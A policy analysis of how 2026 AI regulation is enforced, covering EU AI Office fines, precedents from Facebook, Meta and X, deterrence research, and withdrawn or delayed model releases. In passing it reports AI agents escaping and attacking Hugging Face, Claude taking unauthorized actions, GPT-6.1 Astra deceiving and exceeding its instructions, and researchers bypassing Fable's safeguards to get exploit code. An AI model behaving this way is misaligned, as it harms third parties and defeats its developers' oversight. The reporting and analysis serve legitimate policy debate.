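Outside evaluators could help, but Christoph warns that few are qualified to assess frontier models. Many of the qualified evaluators also work with the developers, so a regulator would have to check for conflicts of interest. The Office could instead make more use of its scientific panel. When Virkkunen met the panel in October, its members warned that leading labs were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported. A formal alert from the panel would give the Office grounds for an evaluation.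 No such evaluation was publicly known by early December.

The new powers have at least improved the Office's bargaining position, because a company that refuses access to its models now risks a fine. In the spring, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. OpenAI offered access to one model, while Anthropic had not yet granted access to its Claude Mythos model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers took effect.

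### Pressure from Washington and from Europe

The Commission also has to consider how the United States would respond to a fine. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Tariffs could cost European exporters far more than any AI fine would bring in, and the commissioners who decide on fines also have to think about trade.

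Such threats lower the expected penalty, as the threat to override state laws does in the United States. If a company sees a one-in-three chance that the Commission will drop a case to avoid a trade dispute, a p of 24% falls to 16%. An American company might also ask Washington to intervene, which European developers such as Mistral can't do.

But the Google case is also evidence that the Commission will fine an American company despite the likely reaction. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to a Financial Times article that Uuk summarises. The EU hopes their victory will make a global agreement on AI easier, though Trump remains in charge of trade policy. The Commission could therefore try to show that its rules work, or it could avoid a quarrel while it negotiates.

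Within Europe, most of the pressure has been for these inquiries to go further. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained in July that Europe had met the Hugging Face attack with "silence". In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the EU needs to be able to check what companies declare about themselves, because the strictest duties depend on those declarations.

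Other European priorities weigh against strict enforcement. The EU wants its businesses to adopt AI quickly, and has amended the AI Act to make it friendlier to innovation. Christoph notes that the proposed amendments would also stretch the Office's existing staff further by giving them more systems to supervise. A fine on OpenAI would not harm European developers, but an order restricting its models could inconvenience many European customers, who would complain to their governments.

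Virkkunen seems to understand the race incentive. She told reporters in October that competition was fierce and that companies under pressure might release undertested products. She also suggested that warnings of extreme danger might be partly marketing, but said a company that believes its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market.

### How long a first fine might take

The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content and other risks on large platforms. Its main duties for those platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, that December. Christoph points out that none of the early cases led to a fine within the first year. The Commission fined X in December 2025, two years after opening the case.

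The table gives an estimate for a case against OpenAI or Anthropic that opens in January 2027. The total in the middle column comes from the X case, and its division into stages is a judgement.

| Months needed | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation up to preliminary findings | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Access to the file and the company's response | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Final decision | 2 | 8 | 12 |
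| Total | 10 | 24 | 36 |
| Date of the fine | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

A case could go faster than the one against X because the companies have admitted the main facts and already answered two rounds of questions, or slower because the Office is new to such cases and must first win the argument over the research exemption. The Commission might prefer to start with a simpler violation, such as an unanswered request, so the first fine under these rules could come sooner and be for that violation instead. An appeal would probably delay the final decision on a fine by years.

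A company that releases four models a year would release eight before a decision in January 2029. Its managers would decide how carefully to test each one without knowing what the Commission can punish.

Despite the attention the escapes have received, it seems unlikely that either company will pay a fine for them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that proceedings open, a 50% chance that the Act applies, a 40% chance that the Commission then finds a violation and fines the company instead of accepting commitments, and an 80% chance that the fine survives an appeal. Together, these guesses give about a 13% chance that the company pays. A $100 million fine would then have an expected cost of $13 million, slightly less than the low estimate of what OpenAI gains from a one-week head start.

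## What earlier fines did to technology companies

Regulators have fined technology companies under privacy and platform laws for years, and those cases are the closest evidence of how AI developers might respond to a fine. In three of the best-known cases, the companies responded very differently. Facebook paid $5 billion and rebuilt its privacy controls. Its parent company, now called Meta, has yet to pay a later fine of €1.2 billion. X changed its service while suing to have its fine cancelled.

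| | Facebook, 2019 | Meta, 2023 | X, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | US Federal Trade Commission | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | European Commission |
| Fine | $5 billion | €1.2 billion | €120 million |
| Share of a year's revenue | 9% | 1% | About 5% |
| Time from opening the case to the decision | 16 months | 33 months | 24 months |
| Position in early December 2026 | Paid | Under appeal, unpaid | Under appeal, paid or guaranteed |

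### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

In March 2018, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated and accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 order by misleading users about their control over their personal information. Facebook agreed to a fine in a July 2019 settlement, so there was no appeal. The FTC described the fine as one of the largest the US government had ever imposed for any violation.

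According to MPR News (2019), the $5 billion fine would hardly affect Facebook, which had nearly $56 billion in revenue the year before. Facebook could certainly afford it, but the fine was 9% of its annual revenue, three times the limit in the EU's AI Act.

The FTC could demand so much only because Facebook was already under an order. When the agency first accused Facebook of deceiving users, in 2011, it had no power to fine the company for that, so it settled for promises, which the order made binding. Breaking them exposed Facebook to civil penalties. The fine came seven years after the order.

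The 2019 settlement also required a privacy committee on Facebook's board, privacy reviews of new products and an outside assessor. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally, and a false certification could expose him to civil or criminal penalties, so shareholders no longer bore all the risk. Meta later said it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019. European law would have required some of that spending anyway, but the conditions probably cost the company at least as much as the fine.

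The dispute continued in May 2023, when the FTC alleged that Meta had broken the new order too, partly by misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on Messenger Kids. Meta denied the allegation.

### Meta's unpaid €1.2 billion

The Irish case was about Meta sending European users' data to the United States. In July 2020 the EU Court of Justice ruled that American surveillance law left such data poorly protected. Meta kept transferring the data under standard contracts, and the Data Protection Commission (2023) found that this broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Commission had opened its inquiry in August 2020, but the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems had first complained about the transfers in 2013, ten years before the decision.

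The Irish regulator did not want to fine Facebook. Other countries' regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which settles such disagreements, overruled it. The EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023) quotes the board's chair calling the violation very serious because the data transfers were systematic and continuous.

The order that came with the fine was a more serious threat to Meta than the fine itself. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning data transfers* gave the company five months to suspend future transfers. Meta's finance chief had told investors that advertising to Facebook users in the EU made up about 10% of the company's advertising revenue, or roughly $11 billion a year. The fine equalled about six weeks of that revenue, although the violation had lasted nearly three years.

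Meta never had to stop transferring data from the EU to the United States. The EU and the United States eased the obligation by agreeing a new legal basis for transfers in July 2023, before the deadline (ISW Legal, *Meta hit with record €1.2 billion fine over EU–US data transfers*, 2023). Meta waited for the law to change, and an AI developer that expects Congress to override the state laws might do the same.

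Meta challenged the EDPB's decision in 2023, but its appeal has hardly begun. DAC Beachcroft lists the case among several similar ones. These cases stalled over whether a company may sue the board at all. WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, was fined €225 million in 2021, and a lower EU court threw out its challenge to the board in December 2022 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). The Court of Justice reversed that ruling in February 2026. Newman (2026) reported in *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling* that Meta's own appeal could now go ahead.

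Irish data protection fines become payable only once a court confirms them. By September 2026 the regulator had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Business Recorder reported in February that all but two of the regulator's completed investigations of large technology companies had faced lengthy legal challenges.

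Because most of the fines are still in court and companies may yet have to pay them, that fraction is not the probability of paying. Meta's Irish arm has set aside €4 billion for data protection fines, according to The Irish Times' *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026). Accounting rules generally require such a provision when a company thinks it will more likely than not have to pay. An appeal can still be worthwhile, as Amazon showed when it got a €746 million fine annulled in Luxembourg. Waiting three and a half years has also already cut the burden of Meta's fine by nearly 40%, assuming the 15% annual return used earlier and no interest owed.

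Some cases take much longer to decide. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026) describes one that began with a single user's complaint in 2018. By May 2026 there was still only a draft decision, which proposed fines of up to €430 million.

### X and the blue checkmark

The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) lists the three violations the Commission found. The best known was the blue checkmark, which misled users about whether an account was genuine. The others concerned X's public database of advertisements and researchers' access to X's data. X publishes no annual accounts, but outside estimates put its yearly revenue at a little under $3 billion.

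X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). It is unclear whether X has paid any money. *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed payment, but also explains that X could have given a financial guarantee instead.

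X agreed to change its service while it fought the fine. In March it proposed remedies for the checkmark, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). In July it promised a better advertisement database and free data for eligible researchers, with an independent audit of both. The European Commission accepted this plan and gave X six months to carry it out, according to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, largely because of weaknesses in the audit. It won't be clear until early 2027 how much X has done.

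Besides the fine, X faced pressure from the Digital Services Act's daily penalties, which can reach 5% of average daily turnover. At that rate, X would owe around $400,000 a day, and the total would exceed the original fine within a year. Article 101 of the AI Act has no clear equivalent to these daily penalties.

TikTok made similar promises without being fined. European Interest's *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on transparency in advertising* reports that the Commission secured commitments from TikTok to improve its advertisement database on the same day it fined X. TikTok had negotiated these before the Commission fined X, so that fine can't have caused them. The Commission had already published preliminary findings against TikTok, and the prospect of a fine may have been enough to persuade it.

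### Whether a fined company behaves better

Meta's later record does not show whether the 2019 fine worked. In October 2026 a New Mexico court ordered the company to pay $25 billion in civil penalties in another privacy case, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Records $9.89 Billion Legal Charge Tied to Teen Social Media Agreement* (2026). But a case can reach judgment many years after the conduct, so the 2026 penalty may not be for anything Meta did after 2019. And no one can observe what Meta would have done without the earlier fine.

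New Mexico's $25 billion penalty against Meta is evidence that American fines on technology companies are not always trivial. Meta reported revenue of $201 billion for 2025, so the penalty is about 12% of a year's sales. If the court applied the state's consumer protection law, which allows $5,000 per violation, it must have counted at least five million violations. California would also need to count a very large number of violations to win a large sum from OpenAI at $2,500 each. Meta has booked a reserve for the penalty but not disclosed the amount (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*), so the final cost is uncertain.

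Research on industries with many similar workplaces can compare companies that paid a fine with companies that did not. *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) examined Pennsylvania manufacturers from 1998 to 2005. Inspections that led to a penalty cut injuries by 19% to 24% a year over the next two years, while inspections without a penalty had no such effect. The researchers also found no such effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees, so the result may not apply to a company like OpenAI.

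These safety penalties were usually a few thousand dollars, and they seem to have worked because the repairs were cheap too. Supplying a missing transparency report is also cheap, like putting a guard on a machine, but delaying a major release by two weeks would cost much more.

### Whether other companies notice

A fine can also change the behaviour of companies that did not pay it. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examined water pollution from 217 American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of that reduction came from the regulator's tougher reputation, and the effect on other mills was almost as strong as the effect on the mill that paid. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. The regulators chose when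 to impose fines, so something else may have changed at the same time. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a fine only by whether the company that paid it changed its behaviour.

Publicity can have a similar effect. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator began issuing press releases about penalties above a certain size. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared cases just above and just below the cutoff, which differed in little except the publicity. After a press release, other nearby workplaces committed fewer violations and had fewer injuries. The regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

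Evidence from competition law suggests that penalties outside the regulator's control can deter companies. Block, Nold and Sidak (1981), in *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement*, found that federal price-fixing cases against American bakers lowered the mark-up on bread, including in neighbouring cities. Government penalties were small at the time, and they attributed the effect to the private damages lawsuits that followed successful prosecutions. An AI developer that skips a test and harms nobody would not face such lawsuits.

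### Compliance before the first fine

Companies often start obeying a law before anyone enforces it, so changes caused by the law itself can be mistaken for effects of fines. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology suppliers they used, many of which collect visitors' data. Within a week of the GDPR taking effect in May 2018, before any regulator had imposed a large fine under it, the websites had cut the number of suppliers they used for EU visitors by 15%.

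By the end of 2018, the overall reduction had disappeared. It lasted only among advertising suppliers, the category regulators watched most closely. A plausible explanation is that website owners feared the worst at first and relaxed when nothing happened. The study can't prove this, but Chloé Touzet raised the same worry about the AI Office's first few months.

The same pattern would be hard to detect among AI developers. Several published safety frameworks before any law required them, so the fact that a developer has one in 2026 is weak evidence that SB 53 changed anything. If a developer quietly dropped tests from its framework after a year without fines, that would be better evidence of a relapse like the one that followed the GDPR.

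### Inspections or bigger fines

Becker's remark that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity suggests spending money on inspectors. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) supports this. It compared 409 randomly inspected California workplaces with 409 similar ones, and injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces. Some of these inspections led to fines, however, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the visit from that of the penalty.

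*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the researchers worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a random group of polluting plants. Compliance barely rose, because inspectors using their own judgement had been much better at finding the worst offenders than random selection was. A few well-chosen evaluations by the AI Office may therefore achieve more than routine checks on every provider.

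In an earlier experiment, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), the same team randomly assigned auditors to plants in Gujarat, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit than auditors under the ordinary system, in which each plant chose and paid its own. The plants then reduced their pollution. Illinois has adopted the ordinary system for AI developers.

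How a regulator distributes fines among violators also matters. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, modelled American air pollution rules, which subject repeat violators to closer inspection and much higher fines. They estimated that removing the escalation while keeping total fines the same would increase pollution damage by 164%. On that evidence, California made a mistake when it removed the higher maximum fine for repeat offenders from SB 53.

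Few of these studies isolate the effect of a fine's size, so they can't establish that inspection matters more. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a review of 58 studies of corporate crime, found that combinations of measures deterred offending more consistently than any single measure.

### How investors react

Facebook's shares fell by about 18% in the ten days after the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018, but recovered within two months. When newspapers reported in July 2019 that the company would be fined $5 billion, its shares rose by nearly 2%, which added about $10 billion to its value, twice the fine. Investors had already expected a fine of about that size, and the settlement ruled out something worse.

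Investors seem to have reasoned similarly about a child protection case in August 2026, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion. The Irish Times' *Investors shrug, but Meta’s $17bn payout comes with a reputational cost* (2026) observes that the deal removed uncertainty about a liability that could have been vastly larger. A calm market on the day of a fine is therefore poor evidence that the fine did the company little harm. Meta's third-quarter operating income fell by 37%, partly because of a $9.89 billion legal charge.

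To measure the surprise, researchers need cases that investors didn't expect. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied British financial regulators that announced nothing until they imposed a penalty. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, they estimate that companies' reputational losses were nearly nine times the fine, on top of the fine itself, but only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors rather than outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found much the same for pollution in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, where companies' market value fell only by roughly the legal cost.

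This weakens the argument that SB 53 works through reputation. The people most at risk from a dangerous model are mostly not its developer's customers. Hugging Face, for example, was not an OpenAI customer when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Even a loss of nine times a $1 million fine would be only $9 million, while by the earlier calculation it would take more than $191 million to deter a company from skipping two weeks of tests.

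In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that cut emissions during official tests. The company's shares lost about a third of their value in two days, even though the extra pollution harmed outsiders. But Volkswagen had also deceived its customers, and investors could foresee enormous legal costs. An AI developer that lies about its tests might see a similar fall if businesses had bought the model because of those tests, or if the lie appeared in a share prospectus.

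### How far the record applies to AI developers

A percentage fine would probably hurt a leading AI developer less than the earlier cases suggest. Facebook's $5 billion fine was 9% of its previous year's sales, or 33 days' worth. A fine of 9% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be $414 million, which the company takes in within two days at its October run rate.

News of a fine should spread more easily in AI than it did among paper mills, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and their lawyers will read every decision. But a regulator overseeing 217 mills can build its reputation through many small cases, while California may get only one or two. Every developer will also notice if California loses its first case.

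The comparison is weakest on detection. The mills had to report their discharges every month, and anyone could see X's checkmarks. Volkswagen is closer to a developer that skips or rigs a test. Its software fooled regulators for about six years, even though they tested the cars themselves. The deception came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road with their own equipment. Outsiders can likewise test a released AI model, but not one its developer has kept internal.

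Escalating fines work only if the early violations are survivable. Seven years passed between Facebook's first order and its fine, and a developer that releases four models a year would release 28 in that time. One of those could cause a disaster before any regulator brought a second case. Regulators can shorten the sequence by acting on small violations, such as a late report or a missing risk rating. The penalty itself would hardly matter, but the next violation would count as a repeat. New York's higher penalty limit for later violations would allow this if the state wins its first case quickly.

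## Releases stopped or delayed without a fine

AI developers lost weeks at least three times in 2026 without paying a fine. The US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release in October, and Anthropic put off training its next model in November. Only the first followed an official order, which probably cost Anthropic more than the largest fine the EU could have imposed based on the company's 2025 sales.

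### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The department's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to the Miami Herald.

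The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. The department let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

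The 19-day withdrawal affected only two of Anthropic's models, and customers could still pay for the others. The maximum EU fine equals about 11 days of sales for a company with steady revenue. For the withdrawal to cost that much, the two models would have had to account for 58% of Anthropic's revenue, with none of their customers switching to an older model.

Anthropic's revenue averaged $890 million a week in the second quarter. At that rate, 19 days are worth about $39 million in the low case and $265 million in the middle case under the formula for the value of a head start. Revenue still more than doubled in that quarter, which included nearly all of the withdrawal, so the immediate damage was probably modest.

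Even so, the middle estimate is almost twice $138 million, the maximum EU fine on Anthropic's 2025 turnover. With a 24% chance of being paid, that fine has an expected cost of only $33 million, whereas Anthropic began losing sales within hours of receiving the letter.

### How a withdrawal takes back the time

A fine lets a company keep the customers it won by releasing early and takes some of its money years later. A withdrawal removes the model while the lead still matters. Suppose that a company gains T days by skipping tests, and that there is a probability p that the government then withdraws the model for W days. If each day on the market is worth the same amount, skipping the tests is unprofitable when

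p × W > T.

The value of a day cancels out when the head start is compared with the withdrawal, so a regulator doesn't need to estimate it. This is a large advantage over a fine, because estimates of the value of a two-week head start range from $48 million to $6.2 billion. But the withdrawal has to be long or very likely. A 19-day withdrawal deters a company from skipping 14 days of tests only if its probability is above 74%. An eight-week withdrawal needs a probability of just over 25%.

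A company can also shorten a withdrawal by fixing the problem, so it has a strong reason to act quickly. Anthropic had its new filter ready in less than three weeks, while California took months just to sue OpenAI. The EU can also order a model off the market, though it had not used that power by early December.

The June order seems to have influenced OpenAI too. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a preview for partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. At the middle estimate of $129 million a week, the delay cost OpenAI about $220 million, or somewhat less because the company was smaller then and the partners could already use the model.

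OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools" it can use if they don't cooperate.

### Error, favouritism and weak legal limits

Anthropic mainly objected that the department had made a mistake. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. In later tests, the company found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

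Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so other researchers with the Amazon report could check the claim. Kessler told the committee that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. But according to Anthropic, the department's AI testing centre later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the case for the withdrawal looks weak.

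Mistaken withdrawals weaken deterrence just as wrongful fines do. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the American and British governments and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. The model's withdrawal despite this testing may discourage other developers from inviting outsiders to look for weaknesses.

Critics also worried that officials could use the power to punish a company they disliked. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* said it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation about a link to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, imagines a president blocking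 one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which the president's family has invested. Conner has no evidence that this has happened, but secret letters to individual companies would make it hard to detect.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules let the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. But a customer who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. The government's best reply is that foreign companies can train their own models on the answers, which Anthropic has warned about. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026)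 considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

House members wrote to the department on 18 June to ask whether it had followed the required consultation and notice procedures (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. A withdrawal can therefore have most of its effect before a judge considers whether it is lawful. That speed makes it effective against a head start, but also dangerous if officials misuse it.

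The government's procedure for later models is no clearer. An executive order of 2 June called for voluntary reviews before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration reportedly completed the framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it, and that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about it. Developers that haven't read the framework can't change their behaviour to comply with it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

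### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive by OpenAI's standards and willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

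Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI less than it would have a few months earlier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two companion models the week before it announced the cancellation (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). If the cancellation delayed OpenAI by four weeks, the head-start formula gives a loss of about $60 million in the low case and $330 million in the middle case. The low case is more plausible because customers already had a very new model.

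SB 53's fines are too small to explain why OpenAI would accept a loss of even $60 million. But OpenAI faced other legal risks. Alabama and the EU's AI Office were already asking it questions, and California's subpoena followed two days after the announcement. Releasing the model after tests had found deception would have been especially risky, because if it had harmed someone, the victim's lawyers could have shown a court that OpenAI knew about the problem. The company may therefore have taken the law seriously while caring very little about fines.

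Legal pressure can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September while investigations were already under way. The difference seems to be that GPT-6.1 did badly on its tests. In February, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics thought its own policy required. Perhaps the later investigations made OpenAI more cautious, but the two models had different problems, and two decisions are too few to establish a pattern.

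The customer explanation fits the facts roughly as well. Gangwar reports that GPT-6.1's main improvement was supposed to be handling tasks without human help. A business that leaves an AI agent alone with its files does not want the agent to exceed its instructions and then lie about it. OpenAI might have rejected the model as a bad product even without regulatory scrutiny.

OpenAI was more likely trying to avoid another scandal than seeking praise. The cancellation came only two months after the Hugging Face attack, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported it before the company confirmed it. Fear of stricter law fits the dates less well, since OpenAI had asked California for a stricter law in August.

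Pressure from staff and other researchers may have contributed to two pauses in training after the summer's serious incidents. OpenAI paused training for two weeks (Kahn, 2026), and Anthropic stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited a letter for the pauses. But the incidents alone would have given both companies a reason to stop.

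Jain said OpenAI wants its development to be safe both inside the company and when it ships a model. If OpenAI also stopped using GPT-6.1 in its own research, the decision would more likely have come from conviction, because customers and the press would never have noticed the internal use. Continued internal use would make commercial motives and fear of lawsuits more likely explanations. OpenAI's public statements don't make clear whether it kept using the model.

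### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of conviction, because no failed test came before it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay.

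If this delays the model's release by six weeks, the delay will cost Anthropic $144 million in the low case and $642 million in the middle case. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the company can start training in January with better methods. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

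The timing also made the delay cheaper for Anthropic. The company had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement, as Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It had already sold the shares, so it no longer needed a new model to raise their price. Amodei wrote only that the company had "recently" decided on the delay, so it is unclear whether it decided before or after the sale. Either way, Anthropic did not use the announcement to attract buyers for its shares.

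RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, observed that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn as Anthropic had, and suspected that Chinese companies were falling further behind. If so, Anthropic could wait without giving up much of its position. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts more caution in this situation.

Anthropic also had political reasons for the delay. It ends around the time the new Congress meets, and Amodei announced it in an essay proposing federal legislation. A company that has already made a sacrifice can argue more convincingly that the law should require the same of its rivals. Fear of stricter law is a poor explanation for the delay, because Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, even during training.

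Legal exposure explains the training delay only slightly better. The European Commission was still questioning Anthropic about its agents' escapes in the summer, and better security would help the company's defence. But none of the laws required Anthropic to delay training.

Amodei is open about the benefits of a good reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the same practices, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top". A safety measure can therefore serve both a company's interests and its principles, so an outsider can't easily tell which motivated it.

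Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have been between training runs anyway. Outsiders can't see the company's training schedule, but Anthropic now gives independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and they could contradict a false account. Because Anthropic is a listed company, shareholders could also sue if it misled them about something so important. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act. Conviction probably explains some of this delay, but Anthropic had unusually little to lose by waiting at the time.

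### Sanctions that follow the gain

Regulators can't rely on developers to delay dangerous models voluntarily, so several people have proposed sanctions that would take away what a company gains by skipping safety work.

California's Attorney General is already seeking one of them, the removal of profits, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The main obstacle there is calculating how much the company gained.

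The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without taking part in a federal testing programme. For a company of Anthropic's size, that minimum would be too small to offset the value of a day's head start, which is $3.4 million at the low estimate and $29 million at the middle one. The maximum daily penalty in the EU's Digital Services Act would be about $7.3 million on Anthropic's estimated 2026 sales.

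Daily fines work better against an open refusal to cooperate than against a secretly skipped test. If the regulator discovers the skipped test a year later, it and the developer will argue over whether the violation ended on the day of release or lasted all year.

Amodei proposes a mandatory waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to improve its future models. If the safety tests take three weeks, a developer that skips them would still have to wait at least 60 days, so it would save no research time. The rule removes the gain from skipping tests instead of punishing the developer. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

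Lifland mainly objects that 60 to 90 days is too short. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He would prefer a longer wait and limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. The rule also lets a developer sell an untested model immediately. The June executive order partly addresses this by letting the government examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with trusted partners. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, an earlier draft allowed 90 days. If the review were mandatory, a developer would gain no extra sales by skipping a three-week test, though a foreign rival outside the rule could still release first.

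Amodei and Conner both want Congress to give the government clear power to block models. Conner would allow only temporary restrictions and would require disclosure and access to the courts, which could prevent another secret letter like the one in June. Lifland supports the power but warns that some judgements will inevitably be disputed because the science of measuring AI risk is still poor.

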